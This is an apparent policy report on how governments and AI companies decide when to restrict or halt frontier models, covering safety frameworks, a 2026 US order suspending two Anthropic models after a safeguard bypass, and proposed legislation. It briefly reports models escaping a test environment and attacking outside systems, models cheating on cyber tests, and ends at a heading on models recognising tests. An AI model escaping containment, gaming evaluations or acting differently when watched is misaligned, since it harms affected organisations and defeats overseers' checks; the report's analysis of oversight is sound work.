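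OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open entirely new routes, and it needs safeguards during development too. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and sets earlier alert thresholds so that staff can respond before a model reaches those levels.

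All three companies rely on words such as "significantly" and "severe", which give decision-makers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision.

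Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected in a field only a few years old. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores do not simply reflect the limits of the science. Stelling and colleagues assessed what the companies had written, and a company might behave better or worse than its document.

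Vague wording matters more now that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. It is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vaguer promise is harder to break. The fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

### The activations since May 2025

Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established this. The safeguards included classifiers (separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones) and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

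Eight days before activating the security standard, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had access to the weights or could request it. The company argued that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but a company that can change a standard so soon before it takes effect has much more freedom than the owner of a nuclear plant.

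ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High capability in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

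These cases count in favour of the policies, because companies accepted burdens without waiting for an accident. Nobody can say whether the activations were false, since the uncertainty that led to them has never been resolved. Such uncertainty tends to persist, because once a model succeeds at all the quick tests, those tests can't rule out the risk for it or its more capable successors. The safeguards therefore become a permanent requirement.

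Activation did not guarantee that the safeguards were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in a report that August. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, but the gap lasted eleven months. Nuclear plants regularly test their diesel generators to catch this kind of fault.

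The research threshold has been even harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy did not yet require one. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, because the model had already reached the top of most of the tests. Those employees know the work better than any outsider, but they also work for the company that would bear the burden if they said yes.

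Judgements about weapons also depend heavily on people. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. An outside review by MCNAIR found that most of the case for this conclusion rested on exercises in which people tried to get the model's help developing such a weapon and the model showed poor strategic judgement.

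### The 2026 change to Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not provide. Anthropic would first try temporary measures with the same level of protection. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was good enough. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

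Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed that general commitment. It lists capability thresholds beside two sets of measures, one that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and a stricter one that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit to following" the stricter set "unilaterally". It kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards and added regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

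Anthropic is still committed to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, broadly one that could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. The trigger therefore now depends on competitors' actions as well as the model's capabilities. For example, neither condition holds in a close race where one competitor is careless.

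Anthropic's main reason for the revision was that a pause by one company might leave the world less safe, because less careful developers would take the lead. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation and the need for safeguards that no company can build alone. A report by the research organisation RAND had called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also thought the old policy discouraged honesty, since declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could force the company to stop work. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, led the revision.

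thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends releasing the model would attract far less attention.

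They are still mildly in favour of the change. A footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But Anthropic's default used to be strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals did not match them, and is now lighter ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The oil-importing countries reversed their default in a similar way when they turned from the sharing scheme to stock releases.

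The collective problem is real, and one company cannot solve it alone. But Anthropic itself decided whether the problem justified changing its commitment, and its board could approve the change without a regulator's consent. The company had acted on uncertain evidence when that meant adding filters at reasonable cost, but it gave up the general commitment before the same uncertainty could require it to stop training.

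Version 3 has not settled the definitions either. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four revisions by July. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it could still pause in other situations. It also rewrote the threshold for automated research twice, and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A model now meets the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles its previous pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If more computation and better algorithms normally increase effective computation ninefold each year, doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A 40-fold increase would fall short. Progress that kept its previous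 pace only because AI offset a slowdown elsewhere would not count either. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue. The company may act on an expected doubling, but if it waits to observe one, the threshold will lag much as a bank's capital ratio does.

### China's emergency framework

China has fitted AI into a system it built for earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security among the dangers that require monitoring and prevention. The country's emergency law divides the work into four phases, and a national standards committee, TC260, applied them to generative AI in guidelines that it issued in September 2025:

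| Phase | What AI providers should do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Plan and invest before anything goes wrong |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch what goes into and comes out of a model, if possible automatically |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly on an emergency they have identified |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess how well they responded |

The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The indicator is therefore mainly an event, such as a cyberattack or tampering with a model, rather than a model's capability. Officials can recognise an incident more easily than a dangerous capability, but some harm may already have occurred by the time they do. China also requires providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mostly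 concern content and ordinary security, not catastrophic risk.

Zhang and colleagues propose filling the early phases with capability thresholds like those of Western companies. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary Chinese framework of this kind, with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can halt further development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory for leading developers. That would give officials a warning before an incident, but they would also have to decide whether a model has crossed a line, a problem Anthropic has faced since 2025.

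## The 2026 order that took two AI models offline, and the powers proposed since

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to stop offering two AI models that were already in use. No American law gave officials an express power to halt a dangerous model, so the department used export controls, the rules on what companies may send abroad. The controls lasted 18 days. By the end of November, members of Congress and Anthropic had proposed several powers designed for halting dangerous models.

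### The voluntary scheme of 2 June

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order that relied on developers' cooperation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, after consulting other officials, which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This section of the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

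The scheme therefore had a secret capability threshold and a named official to apply it. Developers faced no penalty under it for declining to take part. Agencies had only just begun building it when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse, including in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a limited group of customers.

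### From the letter to the withdrawal

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a researcher at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times.

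The requirement took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched off both models that night for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick eased the controls in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the controls on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5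 was available again on 1 July.

As concessions, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reports, citing a letter seen by Reuters. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic's account in the Free Press Journal, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the praise for the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with the shutdown.

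### How an export law reached a hosted model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Giving it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

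Changing the export rules for a whole industry usually means publishing a draft and inviting comments. Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it immediately needs a licence. According to Just Security, the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that none had to. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

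Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second provision fits poorly with a ban that also applied to Canadians and Britons.

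Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. Between 2009 and 2014 the department had advised companies three times that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Anthropic has arguably released nothing, because someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. The department could reply that a rival might copy a model's abilities by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the export rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary programs from the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can sometimes,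 with effort, recover the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests a better argument for the government, which is that some of the answers, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them. The legal question therefore depends on the factual one that divided the two sides. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, leaving little time for a court to examine either question.

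### The directive and the five elements

The executive order and the directive came ten days apart from the same administration, and they answered the five questions about a trigger very differently:

| Element | Executive order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Results of classified cyber tests | A reported way around one model's safeguards |
| Threshold | Secret; the NSA director sets it | None published |
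| Who decides | NSA director, after consulting others | Commerce secretary |
| Consequence | Developer may offer the government early access | No foreign national may use the models without a licence |
| Ending | Early access lasts up to 30 days | Whenever the secretary withdraws it |

Without a published threshold, other developers could not tell how strong their own safeguards had to be. No safeguards are perfect, so every model on the market would fail a standard that required "no known way around" them.

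The evidence was equally hard to examine. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had described the evidence only orally. Officials may have had good reason not to publish a working method of attack, but that reason does not apply to a confidential written account for the company, which had to repair the fault.

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other models had the same capability, who would decide whether to restore access, and on what criteria. They also asked whether the department had followed the public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology for control.

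The controls ended through negotiation. Maldonado points out in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the settlement produced no published standard for what had prompted the order or what had satisfied the government. The controls ended quickly because both sides wanted a quick settlement, but nothing in the arrangement would have stopped them from lasting a year.

### Whether the shutdown was justified

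Rozenshtein summarises the government's version, as given by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a serious way around the safeguards that could make a cyberweapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

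If Sacks is right, speed was a strong argument for the order. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and anyone who learned of the technique could have tried it that weekend. An ordinary rule might have taken months. An early order is also unusually effective against a model on a company's own servers, because the company can switch it off within hours. Those servers gave Anthropic a physical chokepoint, so the R Street Institute's objection that export controls work only where one exists applies better to software people can download. However, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality.

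Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. It said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Before the launch, government testers, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that defeated all of them. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

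Nobody outside the dispute can say whether this was a false activation, because that depends on how much the technique added to what attackers could already do. If other models offered the same help, the shutdown protected no one and sent users to those models. The government's motives were harder to trust because the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic in court since the Pentagon's ultimatum failed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since officials were also reviewing an OpenAI model before its release, in a process OpenAI called unsustainable.

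The losses are hard to count. Hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it went offline, as British lawmakers complained, and allied governments lost tools they used for cyber defence. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers, and foreign buyers to consider Chinese models whose weights they can download, because American officials cannot switch those off. The controls also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the fault.

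Maldonado would have preferred the procedure that security researchers use for software flaws. Officials would disclose the bypass confidentially, give the company a fixed time to repair it, and escalate only if the repair failed. The new filter and the partial return of Mythos 5 show that narrower remedies were available. But according to Sacks, officials had already asked for a repair and Anthropic had refused. A legally enforceable written demand with a deadline would have worked on either version of events.

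The directive also changed the voluntary scheme. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". As with the Defense Production Act, officials may benefit from the power without using it again.

### Bills in the House and Senate

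Three of the four representatives who had questioned Lutnick introduced bills on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a "kill switch" under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The bill followed an incident that month in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the government restrict a risky model without shutting it down.

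Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. It would set audit and reporting duties that vary with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, even when only their own staff use the model involved. The bill would also authorize the government to halt the deployment of dangerous models.

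In September Reuters reported that Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a draft AI bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays the report, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would get or who would run the safety tests.

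### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. The company confirmed it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes how a suspension would work:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, assesses a developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, but not according to the result.
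2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, it tells the department within 72 hours. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
3. The department presents the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who decides whether to suspend the model.

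The draft would bar every other department, agency and official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A letter like Lutnick's would no longer be enough to suspend a model, even from the Commerce Department.

This would answer most of the complaints about what happened in June by providing a published threshold, evidence that a judge can test, and a decision-maker with no stake in the dispute. But according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the evaluator completes its assessment. A long assessment could therefore take far more time than the deadline saves.

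Any numerical threshold has cases just below it, so TechSpot's mocking remark that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable is a weak objection. A more serious problem is that the reported test specifies how large a future harm must be, but not how likely. An evaluator might think there is a 2 percent chance that criminals will use a model to cause $20 billion in damage within a year. The possible damage is 20 times the threshold, but the expected damage, $400 million, is less than half of it. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach opposite answers from the same estimate.

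The word "imminent" is also hard to apply. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes the test as whether the model itself "imminently" risks the harm. Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, but knows of nobody who is trying. A strict judge would say that nothing is imminent. If the police discover someone trying in September, the model will have been in use for six months, and nobody can recall it if its weights are public. A more generous judge might treat the release of such a model as an imminent risk in itself. That would make the test workable, but the word "imminent" would then add little to it.

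A strict test protects developers and their customers from a repeat of the June order. Under that test, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge that a bypass of one model's filters threatened a billion dollars in damage. The department might have succeeded if Sacks's account is right, but would have had no case if Anthropic's is. Either way, the judge would have based the decision on evidence that both sides had seen.

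### Amodei's outline and the waiting period

Six weeks after the draft bill became public, Amodei (2026) asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that it must slow down enough to be safe. He proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the most advanced models. Parekh (2026) sets out the details in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

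Developers would have to assess a model when they begin to train it or use it internally, because it can malfunction or be stolen before its release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, to prevent the kind of secretive decision that took his company's models offline.

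For the pacing measures, he earlier considered capping the computation that companies use to make models more capable, but he now prefers capability thresholds. A qualified agency would block a model that reached a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh notes that this could stop a model even when no harm is imminent, and compares it to a licence to train. The proposal also removes the main weakness of Anthropic's October draft, although the agency would face the same testing problems as Anthropic.

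The speed limit would work more automatically. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Suppose a company finishes such a model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, its researchers could use each new model for 30 days before the next one was finished. If AI sped up the work and a new model came every 60 days, they would always be working with a model at least one generation behind the newest. Unlike a fixed compute threshold, the limit would become tighter as progress accelerated, without anyone resetting it. Each wait would also end automatically, as a stock-market halt does.

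Someone would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The wait would be useful only if evaluators could learn something in that time.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, during which staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. It has also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei calls such steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The proposed legal wait is four to six times as long as Anthropic's. This fits his argument that a company acting alone risks falling behind, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also means that nobody has yet tried the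 longer wait.

| Proposal | Condition | Who decides | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill, July | Certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | A model in operation |
| Senate draft, September | Model judged unsafe | The government, with a challenge in court | Release |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 casualties | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use |
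| Amodei's outline, November | Capability that outpaces safety and security | A qualified agency | Training or release |

### Preparing a plan without a new power

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, takes a more cautious view in its response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to prepare ways to pace the automation of AI research. IFP finds good evidence that this automation is advancing, but much less evidence about how far it will speed up progress or what dangers it will bring.

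IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to write guidelines before they are needed. These would include thresholds for unacceptable risk, if-then commitments, and levels of human oversight. If a company's research crossed a threshold, the government and the company would consider moving staff and computing power from it to safety work, defences against misuse, or wider use of existing AI. IFP does not ask either to commit to the guidelines. It compares the exercise to planning for the day after a sudden jump in capability.

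IFP avoids recommending a binding power partly because it fears misuse. One of its five criteria for new policies is that they should not create a regulator likely to be abused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. The June directive gives that fear some support. It also shows the limits of leaving the law unchanged, because officials who lacked a suitable power used export law instead. If a serious danger appeared, a future government with good guidelines but no statute would probably do the same, although it could at least cite the threshold in the guidelines.

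The center would also need people who can apply the guidelines. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year and earlier proposed a staff of 184. It wants some staff to work inside AI companies so that officials would not first learn of a problem from a competitor or investor.

### Who should write the threshold

The News International raises the objection that Anthropic wrote a bill that would apply to Anthropic itself. Developers know their models better than anyone else, but they also gain from a threshold that is hard to reach. A leading developer may also gain from a strict threshold if smaller rivals cannot afford the testing. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside his company.

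Letting the executive set the threshold is also risky. The NSA director's threshold under the June order is classified, which keeps attackers from learning what the government can detect but also prevents the public from checking whether officials apply it evenly. Congress could write the kinds of harm and the standard of proof into law, and have an agency set and update the tests after public comment. The agency could keep the most sensitive test questions secret but show them to a judge.

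On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, which companies would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on Amodei's essay the same day. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. Their essay proposed no waiting period and no role for the state. A company could follow such limits immediately, without waiting for Congress, but could abandon them just as quickly.

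None of these powers covers every model. As Maldonado notes, a switch-off order works only while the developer hosts the model, so officials would have to examine a model with downloadable weights before its release. Models from other countries may be beyond American law. A judge or agency considering a suspension should therefore ask whether people can get the same capability elsewhere, which was the central factual dispute in June.

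### The bills in December 2026

In September, Trahan and other members of both parties pressed House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By early December Congress had enacted none of the proposals. Until it does, the Commerce Department can try to send another letter. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January will need a sponsor to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, which President Trump could veto. His administration has so far favoured voluntary agreements with the companies, and Kessler told the House in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

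## What the cases share, and where AI differs

Congress would have to settle the same five elements in an AI law that drafters settled, well or badly, in the older powers.

| Case | Indicator | Who decides | Consequence | End rule | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO health emergency | Unusual disease, spread abroad, need for joint action | Director-General, normally after expert advice | Non-binding advice | Director-General ends it | Late for Ebola in 2014 and 2019; governments slow to respond in 2020 |
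| Influenza vaccine contracts | Geographical spread | WHO | Governments must buy vaccine | Britain had no break clause | Surplus vaccine in a mild pandemic |
| World Bank pandemic bonds | Confirmed deaths, spread, growth | Formula | Grants to poor countries | Bonds mature | Nothing for Ebola; late for COVID-19 |
| US emergency declarations | Loosely defined emergency | President or health secretary | Powers under many statutes | Lapse unless the same official renews | Lingering; use for unrelated aims |
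| US stock-market halts | Fall in a share index | Automatic | Usually a 15-minute halt | Fixed time | False in 1997; missed in 2010 |
| US bank capital rule | Capital ratios | Supervisor, with little choice | Restrictions, then closure | Bank restores its capital or closes | Late in 2008–2010; missed in 2023 |
| US nuclear rules | Instrument readings, failed equipment | Automatic, plant staff or NRC | Shutdown or alert | Repair or return to safety | Missed corrosion at Davis-Besse |
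| Defense Production Act | Needs of national defense | President | Priority orders, subsidies, once price controls | Law expires unless renewed | Late price controls; ventilators after the peak |
| Oil-sharing treaty | Loss of 7 percent of supply | Secretariat, unless governments vote to stop it | Cut consumption and share oil | Loss falls below the threshold | Missed in 1979; governments avoid using it |
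| AI company policies | Tests and staff judgement | The company | Stronger safeguards | The company can revise its policy | Gap in safeguards; weakened promise to pause |
| US order of June 2026 | A way around one model's safeguards | Commerce secretary | Licence for foreign users | Secretary withdraws it | Possibly false; cut off users it did not cover |

### Patterns across the cases

Automatic triggers failed mostly because someone had chosen a poor indicator or let a threshold go out of date. The pandemic bonds required deaths in a second country, the oil treaty's trigger was based on barrels and not prices, and limits set in points became outdated as the Dow rose. A trigger like this keeps failing in the same way until someone rewrites it, but the fault is fairly easy to find afterwards. Discretionary triggers failed mostly because officials hesitated to use them and then left them in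 force out of habit. But discretion also allowed the Ebola declaration of May 2026, which a formula would probably have delayed.

Making a trigger automatic does not help if its indicator lags. If a harm doubles every week and the official count runs five weeks behind, the actual harm is 32 times the threshold by the time the count reaches it. Bank capital and confirmed deaths both lagged in this way. The nuclear rule on diesel generators avoids the problem because staff test the generators before anyone needs them.

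Officials hesitate longest over severe measures. They put off closing banks, shutting Davis-Besse and sharing oil, while a 15-minute trading halt has few opponents. They did take a drastic step in one weekend when they rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, but the bank had already failed and nobody doubted the danger. Officials who apply an AI capability threshold will usually face a harder decision, because the drawbacks of acting will be certain while the harm is still only predicted.

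Practice and deadlines seem to help. Nuclear plant staff rehearse declaring an emergency and have 15 minutes to do it, while WHO had no deadline for considering Ebola in 2014. But the fields that rehearse most also have the clearest indicators, which may explain part of the difference. A deadline can also force a decision without improving it.

### Developers hold most of the evidence

AI developers usually test their own models and see the early signs of trouble first. A developer may see a model help someone plan a weapon but not learn what that person does next, and police who find the weapon may not know about the conversation. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry" and argues that developers have the least incentive to report what they see.

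Other fields also rely on operators' own reports. Banks compile their capital ratios, nuclear plant staff declare emergencies, and governments notify WHO of outbreaks. These arrangements work tolerably well when outsiders can check the reports and punish false ones. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommended putting auditors inside AI companies, on the model of the NRC's resident inspectors, and interviewing employees regularly. Inspectors also have to understand what they see, which those at Davis-Besse failed to do.

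Developers sometimes report against their own interest. After incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". But developers don't see everything. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence services and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

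### Tests can understate a capability

Many tests stop an AI agent after it has used a fixed number of tokens. Until late 2025, a larger allowance rarely changed the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since found that the size of the allowance matters a great deal.

AISI measures a model's skill at cyberattacks by its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a leading horizon of roughly 2 hours when models had 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours when they had 50 million. If a law set its threshold at eight hours, the same model would be far below it with the smaller token budget and far above it with the larger one.

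The allowance also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller allowance, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. With the larger one, the recent trend was about 60 percent steeper, which would mean doubling roughly every three months.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the same effect in other subjects. They ran six models on five sets of problems in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, allowing 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. Newer models usually gained more from the extra tokens. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, much as an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked. Extra tokens made little difference on the medical questions, where a model cannot easily check its own work.

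The obvious remedy is to write the token allowance into the threshold and raise the allowance until the score levels off. If the score is still rising when the test ends, officials should treat it as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Larger allowances cost more, and they can make the test too easy to measure what a model can do. AISI found that without a token cap, models solved so many of its shorter tasks that it could no longer calculate a time horizon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes further ways to bring out hidden ability, such as giving the model tools or testing a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.

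Scores can also be too high. Every model in one AISI analysis of cyber tests sometimes tried to cheat, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer.

### Models that recognise a test

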